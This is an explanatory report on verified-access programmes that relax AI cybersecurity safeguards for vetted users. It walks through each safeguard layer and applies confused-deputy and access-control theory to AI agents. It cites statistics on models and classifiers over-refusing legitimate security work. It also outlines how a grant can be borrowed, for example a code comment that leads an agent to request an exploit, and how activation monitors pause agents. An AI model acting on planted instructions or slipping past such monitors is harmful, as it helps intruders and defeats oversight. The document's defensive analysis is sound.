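# Carrying a verified user's permission through every AI safeguard

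## What verified access changes, and the safeguards a request passes through

Under verified access, an AI company checks who a user is and what work they do, then lets them do things that its safeguards block for everyone else. Some companies call this trusted access. Most of the users are security professionals, who look for weaknesses in computer systems so they can be fixed. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program. The permission that the company records after its check is called a grant, and a named level of grant, such as Daybreak Blue, is called a tier.

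The programmes exist because safeguards against attackers also stop defenders. In August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates on the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The text of a request often does not show whether the request is harmful. Suppose an engineer at a payroll company gives a model the code for the company's login page and asks it to find a way past the password check and write a program that proves the method works. She wants to confirm that the flaw is real before she pulls colleagues off other work to fix it. An intruder who has obtained the same code can send the same request and use the program to break in, which is why this kind of work is called dual use.

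In its explanation of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Ransomware is prohibited, for example, while patching a known flaw is benign. The engineer's request is high-risk dual use, along with penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent) and most other work that imitates an attack. For this category, Anthropic writes, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A filter that checks only the conversation has no good way to determine either. A grant establishes who is doing the work but only partly establishes the authorization. The company knows that the engineer does security work, but it usually has only her employer's word that the system's owner has consented to a particular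 test.

### One request, layer by layer

When an engineer with a grant sends her request, several components can block it, alter it, hand it to another model or penalise her for it. Each of these components is a safeguard layer. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written before GPT-6 Astra was released, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption. The two companies arrange the layers differently, and some layers run at the same time, so the order below is approximate.

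The service looks first at her account, where it can check whether she has logged in, which organisation she belongs to, whether that organisation has a grant, and whether the account has a bad record. These checks were already in the stack in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that any logged-in user could reach the model's full abilities at first, but people who often used the high-risk dual-use functions had to verify their identity to keep them.

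Next, an input classifier checks the request. OpenAI uses two models in sequence. A fast model detects whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the content by type of threat. On hard cases that OpenAI assembled to test it in February, the slower model caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, and only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged in the flagged categories. Ordinary traffic is easier to classify, but OpenAI deliberately chose to block some harmless work in order to miss fewer attacks. Anthropic makes the same choice with what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

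Instead of refusing a flagged request, a router can pass it to a fallback model, a less capable model that answers in place of the one the user chose. OpenAI did this with some high-risk requests made to GPT-5.3-Codex. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that Anthropic does the same in biology, routing questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design from Fable 5 to the older Opus 5.

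If the request reaches the intended model, the model itself may decline it. This trained refusal doesn't depend on a filter. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a request for a macOS tool that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main general model, refused the request under ordinary safeguards and again for a user with Daybreak Blue, for whom OpenAI had lifted the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, answered it.

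How much a grant achieves therefore depends on which layer was blocking the request, and OpenAI's measurements allow a rough estimate. One set of requests asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is a program like the engineer's that shows a flaw to be usable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of these under ordinary safeguards and 90% with Daybreak Blue, a grant that only the filters recognise. Nearly all the blocking must have come from the filters. Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on a separate set of harder requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing authentication. It raised the same model's completion rate from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

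Output classifiers check the model's answer as the model writes it. For Astra, these include classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, OpenAI pauses the stream and runs a separate check, which either blocks the answer or lets it resume. So the engineer can see part of her program appear and then stop.

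Astra has another monitor at this stage, which compares an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's instructions and can pause or end a task when the agent seems to be going beyond them. OpenAI warned before the launch that this monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including security work. A cyber grant may not prevent these interruptions, because the monitor checks for misbehaviour by the model, whereas the grant is based on trust in the user.

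The last layer acts after the answer is sent. Automated systems, and in some cases people, review flagged sessions and look for patterns across an account's history. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI counted strikes against each account. For Astra, the consequences can range from extra monitoring to a stricter blocking configuration to a ban. The signals OpenAI mentions include repeated attempts at exploit chaining and vulnerability research at scale, which are also part of a penetration tester's normal work. OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and gives this as a reason for expanding verified access.

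Nearly all of these layers are system-level safeguards that run outside the model, and a company can configure them for one account or even one request. The trained refusal, however, is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which all customers of a model share. One way around this is to train a second model that refuses less and let only approved users select it. OpenAI has done so several times, most recently with *GPT‑6 Cyber* in November 2026.

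Developers can also train one model with two refusal boundaries and switch between them, as OpenAI has done with Astra. OpenAI says it can turn on a stricter boundary for accounts it assesses as higher risk, and Astra then refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do. Biology has a similar setting. OpenAI built the switch to restrict suspicious accounts, but it is important for verified users because it shows that a trained refusal can respond to something about the account.

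### Where the tiers came from and what they permit

Proposals for this kind of access predate the cyber programmes. In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which included restricting dangerous abilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses among its measures against misuse. A month later, in *Asymmetry by Design*, Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued for a security strategy they called differential access. It had three degrees: promote access to low-risk abilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the riskiest by default. Even under the strictest option, they wanted defenders to get access first so that defenders could prepare for attackers who would eventually have similar tools.

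The programmes of 2026 mostly resemble the middle option. OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, and split it into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one access level until October, when it expanded to three. As of December 2026, the tiers were as follows.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
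| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Sorting and assessing vulnerabilities, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals, companies, governments |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, with access to specialised models | Organisations only |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
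| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Penetration testing, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations only, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Testing critical infrastructure such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only, up to 25 users |

Specialized Access is a narrow tier, and Anthropic reviews every application for it in collaboration with the US government. Running a power company does not by itself qualify an applicant.

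A tier's name can suggest more access than its holder gets. OpenAI ties each tier to particular models, and the newest models need the higher tier. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It reduces them on GPT-6 Astra only inside an organisation that also has Daybreak Red, and on GPT-6.2 Astra the user must have Red. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits rose from 2.4% to 92% with Daybreak Blue. However, an independent researcher with their own Blue grant does not get that setting, and individuals cannot apply for Red. An approved grant also has no effect until someone switches it on, and on most of both companies' business products an administrator has to do this.

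Some things stay forbidden in every tier. Anthropic prohibits these:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

OpenAI's restrictions depend mainly on authorization. At every tier, users may not compromise a system with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission they have, and they may not pass their access on to customers or other outsiders. OpenAI also continues to monitor use and block the highest-risk kinds of help. This focus on authorization matters for the safeguard layers because a classifier has some chance of recognising ransomware from the code alone, but code for breaking into a login page looks the same whether or not the owner has consented.

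Work that a tier permits can still be blocked. Anthropic warns approved users that, while it refines its safeguards, models may refuse allowed work and classifiers may block it. OpenAI tells customers that some safeguards can still apply even with Daybreak Red.

Biology has comparable programmes, though they are less uniform. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* lets vetted organisations use its general models for dual-use work in the life sciences, and a separate application covers GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for biology. The general-model programme grew out of the earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which was for select institutions that had service agreements with OpenAI. Anthropic has moved more slowly. In August 2026 its Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug development, and *Expanding support for scientists* described an access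 programme for life scientists that Anthropic was setting up with the US government and that had just enrolled its first participants.

Neither company lets a grant in one field apply in the other. OpenAI's cyber and biology programmes have separate eligibility rules. Anthropic's cyber grant adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester with Specialized Access who asks about toxins faces the same biology classifier as an unverified user. This is reasonable, because nobody checked the tester's credentials in toxicology. Verification therefore always applies to a particular field of work, and usually to a particular model and organisation as well.

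### Two errors

Verified access can fail through a dropped authorization, in which a single layer ignores a valid grant even though the others honor it. For example, the engineer's account shows the right tier and the input classifier lets her request through, but an output classifier that never received the setting stops the program halfway. She at least knows that something went wrong. If a router sends her request to a fallback model and nobody tells her, she may get a weaker analysis, conclude that the login page is sound, and leave the flaw unfixed.

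Honouring a grant for the wrong person or purpose is also a failure. Someone may steal the engineer's login, or a program that works with her permissions may take instructions from a stranger. The engineer herself may use the model against a competitor's login page. OpenAI's threat model for Astra lists compromised accounts and use outside the approved scope as risks among trusted users. A layer that checks only the account record will let all of these requests through, because the record correctly shows that the account has the grant.

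## The confused deputy, and how computer systems record permission

Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that works with the engineer's permissions but takes instructions from a stranger. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy says the story is nearly true, with only inessential details changed.

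### How a customer overwrote the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file where it would write debugging information.

At some point Tymshare's staff made the compiler collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. The statistics went into a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", a mark that let a program write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information. Then this happened:

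1. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file ran the compiler and gave BILL as the destination for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, with a request to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a home files license and that BILL was in its home directory, so it opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote debugging information over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

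Every check passed correctly. Customers were allowed to run the compiler and choose where its output went, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. Nothing checked whether the customer was allowed to write to BILL, and the operating system could not check this because the request came from the compiler. The compiler was running with two sets of permissions, its own and the customer's, and had no way to specify which set to use.

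Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse every name in SYSX, because some people have legitimate access to that directory. If it refuses only BILL, the other sensitive files in SYSX remain exposed, and someone has to update the compiler whenever a new one appears. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, but became unsafe when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

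Tymshare's fix was a system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler state, before opening a file, whether it was acting on its own authority or the customer's. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. However, some applications needed more than two hats, and files were not the only things that needed protecting. The rules for opening a file had also been growing already, and the last version Hardy wrote down needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

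### The access matrix and its two readings

The usual way to describe who may do what is a table called the access matrix, which goes back to Lampson's *Protection* (1971). Each row is a subject, meaning a user or program that can act. Each column is a resource, and each cell lists what that subject may do to that resource. For Hardy's case the matrix looks like this:

| | Customer's own file | STAT | BILL |
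|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | nothing | nothing |
| Compiler | write, while running for this customer | write | write |

A system can store this table by column, so that each resource has a list of the subjects that may use it. This list is called an access control list, or ACL. The ACL for BILL would include the compiler and presumably someone in accounting.

It can also store the table by row, so that each subject holds a list of the things it may use. The entries in such a list are capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits its use. (In writing about AI the same word usually means what a model is able to do, which is a different idea.)

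Both versions contain the same cells, and neither shows what went wrong at Tymshare, because the damage came from how the compiler used its entry under BILL. That entry was broader than it needed to be, but it followed from a permission the staff had deliberately given.

### Ambient authority

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world without keys, where a door opens by itself if the person in front of it is worthy. When a program opens a file in Unix, for example, it supplies the file's name, and the system checks whether the program's permissions cover the request. Because the program presents no credential, it can't make the system check the customer's permissions instead of its own.

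Web browsers have the same weakness. Once someone has logged in to a site, the browser attaches the login cookie to every request it sends there, even when another site's page triggered the request. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay by the programmer Tyler Close, applies this to clickjacking. An attacker builds a game page and lays an invisible copy of another page on top, so that a privileged button covers the spot where the player will click. The player tries to click on the game and turns on their own webcam instead. Close proposes putting an unguessable secret in the address of the page with the button. The attacker doesn't know the address, so the attacker's page can't load that page.

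The secret address works because it combines the name of a thing with permission to use it. Capabilities do this for everything in the system. In Hardy's version, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT and for nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the destination file instead of typing its name. The customer has no capability for BILL to give, and typing "BILL" has no effect because names no longer open files. The compiler writes statistics with one capability and debugging output with the other, so it needs no code to check whom it is acting for.

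Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority", meaning that anyone who can point a deputy at a resource already has the right to use it. Giving the compiler separate keys would not be enough, because if it tried each one until the file opened, it would still destroy BILL.

### Are lists and capabilities equivalent?

Many people came to believe that ACLs and capabilities were formally equivalent because both can be read off the same table. Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth. Their main objection is that the table shows permissions at one moment but doesn't specify how they may change, and real systems differ a good deal on that. In an ACL system, someone who can change one entry in a file's list can generally change the whole list. In a capability system, each subject manages the capabilities it holds and can pass them on.

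ACLs and capability systems also tend to differ in their subjects. An ACL has to name its subjects, so administrators prefer long-lasting ones, such as user accounts. Capability systems treat every running copy of a program as a subject, so one run of the compiler can have fewer permissions than the next. AI grants mostly go to long-lasting subjects, since a company verifies an account or an organisation rather than a single run of an agent.

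The USENIX Security conference rejected the paper, as Mark Miller told a mailing list at the time. Years later Jerry Leichter complained that the paper compared improved capability systems with plain ACLs. He argued that defenders of ACLs could improve their systems too, and that some had. The VMS operating system, for example, combined a file's own list with lists for the process, the group and the whole machine. He also thought the paper had picked examples that suited capabilities. Frantz (2015), who quotes Leichter in a post also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, replied that the paper relied on no extensions, because systems of the kind it describes were already running in the 1970s. His reply answers the historical complaint but doesn't show that better ACLs would fail.

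One serious attempt at a better ACL is stack inspection, which Fournet and Gordon's *Stack Inspection* (2002) analyses. Before a sensitive operation, the system examines the whole chain of callers and allows only what all of them may do. This would have protected the billing file, because the customer can't write to BILL and so the compiler couldn't either while working for the customer. But the customer can't write to STAT either, so the compiler could no longer record its statistics. Stack inspection therefore includes an override that lets trusted code take responsibility for a particular operation. As with switching hats, the compiler's programmer would have to choose the right authority for each write, using the override for the statistics and never for the debugging output.

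The chain of callers also has to be visible, and it usually isn't between separate services. Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues that the ACL model can't make correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two principals (people, organisations or programs that can have permissions), because the necessary information is lost from one message to the next. If a customer sends a request to a platform and the platform sends it on to an AI company, the AI company sees the platform's account, not the customer's.

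Alan Karp, a computer scientist who favours capabilities, makes a milder claim in a 2025 exchange with David Chadwick. Karp had worked through about ten hazards and found that an ACL system could handle all of them, but with much more complexity, and in one case only by breaking the law. This is probably the most defensible form of the argument, and it fits Hardy's experience, since switching hats did stop the attack.

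Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) studied the question formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They designed a very small programming language and gave it two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks a program's rights each time the program writes to a location in memory. Under the capability rules, the system checks earlier, so a program can't obtain a write reference to a location it has no right to change.

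They proved that the access control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow. The capability rules also forbid some steps that access control allows. For example, suppose a program may write to location A but not to location B, and it stores a reference to B inside A. Access control lets the program finish because it never writes to B. The capability rules stop it because it may not have a reference to B at all. The two sets of rules are therefore not equivalent, even though both prevent unauthorized writes. The proof covers capability systems in which holding a reference is enough to use it, the kind that Miller and colleagues defend.

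### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Rajani and colleagues also reached a result that is less welcome to supporters of capabilities. They wrote what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free from confused deputy attacks. Take any location that an attacker would like to change. When the program has finished, at least one of these must be true of it:

- The final value is the same whatever code the attacker ran.
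- The attacker could have written that final value there directly, without the deputy.

Hardy's compiler fails on both counts, and capabilities fix it. But capabilities don't stop two other attacks that Rajani and colleagues describe. In the first, a privileged program copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into a location the attacker can't. If the attacker writes 42 to the source, 42 appears in the destination. The attacker never passes the program a reference to anything. The program uses its own capability on the location its programmer intended, and only the content is malicious. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the web server carries them out. In the second attack, the privileged program writes 41 or 42 depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker controls.

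Capabilities do guarantee safety if neither the privileged code nor the initial memory contains any references to the protected locations the attacker is interested in. Rajani and colleagues concede that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

Their alternative is to track where values come from. The system labels each value as no more trusted than the least trusted source that influenced it, and it refuses to write a low-trust value to a high-trust location. To catch the attack with 41 and 42, the system has to track influence through the program's decisions as well as its data, which makes the method slower. Some influence is legitimate. For example, a compiler's bill should depend on the program the customer submitted. A programmer can therefore mark code as endorsed, which exempts it from the definition.

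How much this counts against capabilities depends on how "confused deputy" is defined. In Miller's 2026 thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Karp defined it in one line: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." By that definition, the copying program is not a confused deputy, because the attacker supplied a value but did not designate a resource. Karp says the problem has nothing to do with badly checked inputs. Rajani and colleagues use the term more broadly, which seems more helpful for AI services because the harm in a request for an exploit can lie entirely in the content.

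Even on Karp's definition, a capability system can contain confused deputies. In July 2026, Karp asked in the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy* whether anyone had proved otherwise. William Leslie replied with the counterexample of a deputy that keeps its capabilities in a lookup table and lets the client choose one. Miller added that the argument in *Capability Myths Demolished* covers only deputies that refer to resources purely by capability. He called this "such a severe restriction" that many normal deputies don't meet it, though he thinks most of those are safe anyway.

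AI agents look a lot like Leslie's counterexample. A user writes "check the payroll database", and the agent picks the matching connection from the ones it has. The user names the resource in ordinary English, but the permission to use it belongs to the agent. Making each connection a capability would not change that unless the user had to supply the one for payroll.

### Rules over attributes

Large organisations often find it impractical to list every user against every resource, and write rules instead. The standard account is NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) wrote for US federal agencies. In attribute-based access control, or ABAC, the system decides by comparing attributes with a policy. The attributes describe the subject, the object and the requested operation, and in some cases the conditions in the environment. A rule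 for the payroll engineer might read:

> Permit a request for a proof-of-concept exploit if the user works on the security team of an organisation that has a cyber grant and owns the system under test, and today's date is within the approved test period.

The user's team and the organisation's grant are attributes of the subject. Ownership is an attribute of the object, writing an exploit is the operation, and the date is an environment condition.

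This does more than a bare list. Security World's *NIST 800-162* points out that many subjects can reach many objects without anyone specifying each pairing. If the engineer moves to the marketing department, the rule stops applying to her as soon as her personnel record changes. The rule can also include the owner's consent and a time limit, which are missing from an account record that shows only Daybreak Blue.

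But a rule works only if the attributes it receives are accurate. The AI company usually has only the customer's word about who owns the login page, so a rule that depends on ownership allows whatever the engineer asks for.

ABAC also doesn't specify whose attributes to use. Hardy's home files license was in effect an attribute rule that let a program with the license write to any file in its home directory. The operating system applied the rule correctly, and the billing file was still lost. Karp made the more general point in 2025 that the policy decision point, the component that evaluates the rules, can take in any amount of extra information, even whether two countries are at war, but it still receives a confused deputy Bob's request as a legitimate request from Bob.

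A rule could refer to the person behind Bob, but that person's identity, or a narrower permission, would then have to be sent with the request. Signed tokens are one way to do this. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a digital identity industry group, says that systems that decide by identity, role or attributes are comparatively poor at this kind of sharing.

### Who the deputy is in an AI service

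Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a definition for agents. They describe permissions with a set *R* of pairs, where (*a*, *b*) belongs to *R* if *a* may access or influence *b*. This is the access matrix in another notation, with the agent as one more row. A confused deputy attack occurs when a logged-in user starts a task, the agent takes an action that accesses some target, and

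(user, target) ∉ *R* while (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

In their example, an employee asks the company's agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets the salaries. The employee does not need to trick the agent and may not know that the information is restricted. This case supports Miller's remark in the July thread that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy".

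The definition is easy to apply wherever *R* is recorded, but the formula is too broad. It also fits Hardy's compiler when it writes its own statistics to STAT, because the compiler can write to that file and the customer can't. Siu and colleagues add a condition in prose, that the agent should have acted with the user's permissions and not its own. This condition holds for BILL but not for STAT, and *R* doesn't record that difference. A system that enforced the formula literally would need a separate record of what the agent may do on its own behalf.

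In another respect the definition is narrow, because the instruction has to come from the logged-in user. If the agent obeys a sentence that a stranger has hidden in an email, Siu and colleagues classify the attack as indirect prompt injection, which requires that an unauthenticated source caused the action and that the action doesn't serve the user's task. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls the same situation a confused deputy and treats the model as an untrusted parser inside an application that has real authority. Someone without a grant can benefit from another person's grant by either route, so verified access has to deal with both.

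The hidden sentence is harder to catch because a language model receives the engineer's instructions and the stranger's sentence as one stretch of text. Hardy's compiler received the customer's file name as a separate item, so a programmer could attach the customer's authority to it. Siu and colleagues assume a function that identifies which input led to an action, but they acknowledge that a perfect version may not exist.

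In an AI service, then, the parts of Hardy's story can fall to different parties:

| Situation | Deputy | Permission it uses | Who might borrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer runs a coding agent | The agent | Her cyber grant | Whoever wrote a file or web page that the agent reads |
| A security platform sends its customers' requests to a model | The platform | The platform's cyber grant | A customer whom nobody has verified |
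| A company gives an agent access to its internal systems | The agent | Its access to the database | An employee who lacks that access |

An attacker would borrow a cyber grant to get the restricted work itself. Suppose the engineer's agent is reviewing a software library written by outsiders, and one of them has used a code comment to ask for a working exploit against another company's server. The agent treats the comment as part of its task and asks the model for the exploit. The filters let the request through because it comes from her account, which has the grant. Her grant is ambient authority, since it covers everything her session sends and she never chose to use it for this request.

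A stolen login is a different problem from a confused deputy, because the thief uses the permission directly, without going through a deputy. The same is true when the engineer misuses her own grant, so keeping her authority separate from other people's would not stop her.

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values. Assigning a tier is a decision of the first kind. Daybreak Blue records that the engineer may have the model validate vulnerabilities, but it does not record whose login page the model is about to attack or who asked for the attack.

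## Permission attached to an account or organisation

The simplest place to keep a grant is the customer's account record. The engineer's requests don't have to mention the grant, because every request already carries a login or an API key (a secret string that a program sends to identify itself) that links it to the account. A safeguard layer that would normally block the request looks up the account's tier and applies the looser setting.

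Permission attached to an account or organisation is an access control list whose entries are customers. Hu and colleagues point out in their NIST guide that with such a list, the owner decides who gets access before any request arrives, and the decision stands until somebody changes it.

### The case for the account record

Deciding permission in advance suits the evidence AI companies collect. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a company's in-house testing team for proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also show its skill, for example through testers' certifications or a redacted report. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team reviews are running late. Nobody could repeat such a review for every message, and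 the result would rarely differ from one message to the next. Even a design that sends permission with each request needs a stored record to start from.

One item on Anthropic's list does concern individual tests. In it, the applicant confirms that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test beforehand. But this is a promise about future tests, and no one can tell from the account record whether it was kept.

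An account-level grant also works with existing software. The engineer's code editor and her nightly scanning script can send the same requests as before, so the companies that make her tools don't have to add anything. On Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, access turns on automatically after approval.

Revocation is also simple, because the AI company changes one record, though there may be a short delay. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells administrators to allow up to about 15 minutes for a changed setting to reach an API project and about 10 minutes for a ChatGPT workspace. A mistaken change takes effect just as easily. For example, some individual Daybreak Blue users lost access when OpenAI removed it because of a fault in its verification process.

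Someone still has to notice that a grant should end. Hu and colleagues warn that users accumulate privileges when nobody removes old entries from a list. If the engineer moves to marketing and her administrator forgets to update her access, she keeps the grant, because the AI company doesn't see her employer's personnel records.

Attaching permission to an account or organisation also means there is no separate token to leak. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the login and API key must still be kept secret, and the permission makes them more valuable to a thief.

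Responsibility is easier to assign because an owner or administrator applies and accepts the terms on the organisation's behalf, and the organisation answers for what happens under its account. If someone misuses the grant, the AI company knows whom to contact and which account to restrict.

### Trusted Access for Cyber at its launch

OpenAI started with this design. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 5, 2026) called the programme "an identity and trust-based framework". OpenAI would judge dual-use requests, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", partly by who sent them.

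OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes different ways to join. Individuals verified their identity on a ChatGPT page. Enterprises asked their OpenAI representative for access, which covered their "entire team by default". Researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. The usage policies still applied to everyone, and OpenAI still aimed to prevent data theft, malware creation, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

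An account whose requests OpenAI was rerouting to GPT-5.2, its fallback model, could also regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the programme. OpenAI hoped that very few users would need to do this. It planned to replace most account-level safety checks with request-level ones, so that restrictions would apply only to a suspicious message and not to the sender's whole account. The plan did not change the permission, which stayed attached to the account.

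Enabling the payroll company's whole team would have spared the engineer from applying separately. It would also have covered her colleagues in accounts, whose work gave OpenAI no reason to relax its safeguards. OpenAI had grounds to trust the company, but it hadn't examined each employee or each program the company ran.

By the time GPT-5.5 was its main model, OpenAI was telling customers to use the approved organisation or workspace only for internal security work, not for applications that served their own customers. A company that wanted to give only certain employees access had to arrange a separate internal organisation or workspace with its OpenAI contact and add only those people.

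### From one organisation ID to workspaces and roles

Anthropic's programme also began with whole organisations. An organisation here is an account with its own ID, and one company can have several. For example, a company's Claude account and its account on Claude Console, the site where developers manage their use of the API, are two organisations.

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email a customer received on September 2, lifted the default block on dual-use work for one organisation ID. A team that used several organisations had to apply for each. An approved engineer who signed in to her personal workspace was again subject to the ordinary safeguards. Hu and colleagues illustrate the same principle with a woman who works as a gate guard for one company during the week and as a shift manager for another at weekends. Her qualification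 as a guard gives her no authority to guard the second company's gate.

The email also limited the approval to the uses the customer had described in its application. But Anthropic had lifted its default block on dual-use work for the whole account, so this limit seems to have depended on monitoring afterwards and on Anthropic's right to narrow or revoke the approval.

In October 2026 Anthropic separated the issuing of a grant from its assignment. Anthropic issues the grant to an organisation, and on its larger business products an administrator then decides which part of the organisation gets it. The arrangement differs by product:

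| Product | Where the grant attaches | Whom or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Ultra | The individual's account | That person |
| Team | The whole organisation | Every user |
| Enterprise | A custom role | Members with that role |
| Claude Console | A workspace | Requests from that workspace |

On Enterprise, an owner creates or edits a custom role, chooses the groups of employees that need it and adds the grant. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* explains that these roles also control which features members can use, so a company can manage cyber access along with its other permissions. Members with a built-in role don't get the grant.

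In Console, the administrator selects a workspace other than the default one. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the grant applies only while the workspace meets the programme's requirements. Anthropic doesn't explain why the default workspace is excluded, but a likely reason is that requests go there when nobody has chosen a workspace for them, so a grant on it could unintentionally cover much of the organisation.

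OpenAI made nearly the same change. An API organisation's owner can now turn Daybreak on for selected projects, but not for a default project. In ChatGPT, a workspace owner can turn it on for selected roles, and OpenAI advises leaving it off in the workspace-wide settings. OpenAI warned that some organisation-level access might continue during the migration from the old arrangement.

### Why the unit of approval grew smaller

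One reason was that a company may use the same AI account for its employees' work and for the products it sells. If the grant covered the whole organisation, the payroll company would have to either relax the filters on its customers' messages or move its security work to another organisation, with new keys and perhaps a new application. OpenAI says its project controls are meant to isolate access without a separate API organisation. Anthropic similarly lets a Console customer put the grant on an internal workspace and serve its own customers from another.

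The risk from outsiders depends on the kind of access they get. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model, since a malicious user can try to steer it. Someone who receives only a finished patch has much less opportunity to do so. For this reason, Anthropic's current programme treats internal and external use separately, so a company approved for its own security work needs another approval before it can use the grant to serve customers.

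Anthropic's move to several tiers was probably another reason. An organisation-wide setting was crude but workable when there was one level of access, but with three it would give an accountant the same permission as a penetration tester. Anthropic now recommends Red Team Access for employees who test systems by attacking them, and Specialized Access only for the small group whose work is still blocked at that level. It recommends Defense Access for the rest of the security team and for developers who do some security work, and no grant for everyone else.

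Data retention was another reason to attach permission to a unit smaller than an organisation. Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form, excluded organisations with a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* later allowed those that used the API to take part by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on, while keeping the agreement for most of their work.

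Attaching permission to smaller units leaves more settings for someone to get wrong. The engineer may still be blocked after approval because her administrator hasn't assigned the grant, she is in the wrong workspace, or she has a built-in role. Team plans avoid this by covering everyone, but then the company can't exclude anybody.

### The scheme as an attribute rule

Anthropic's conditions for Console customers can be combined into one attribute-based rule. It applies to a request that the cyber safeguards would otherwise block:

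> Lift the default block if:
>
> - the organisation has a tier that covers the requested activity, and no tier prohibits that activity;
> - an administrator has assigned that tier to the workspace that sent the request;
> - the use is internal, or Anthropic has approved the service or product for external use; and
> - the workspace retains data, or the organisation is exempt from retention and the use is internal.

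If any condition fails, the ordinary safeguards apply.

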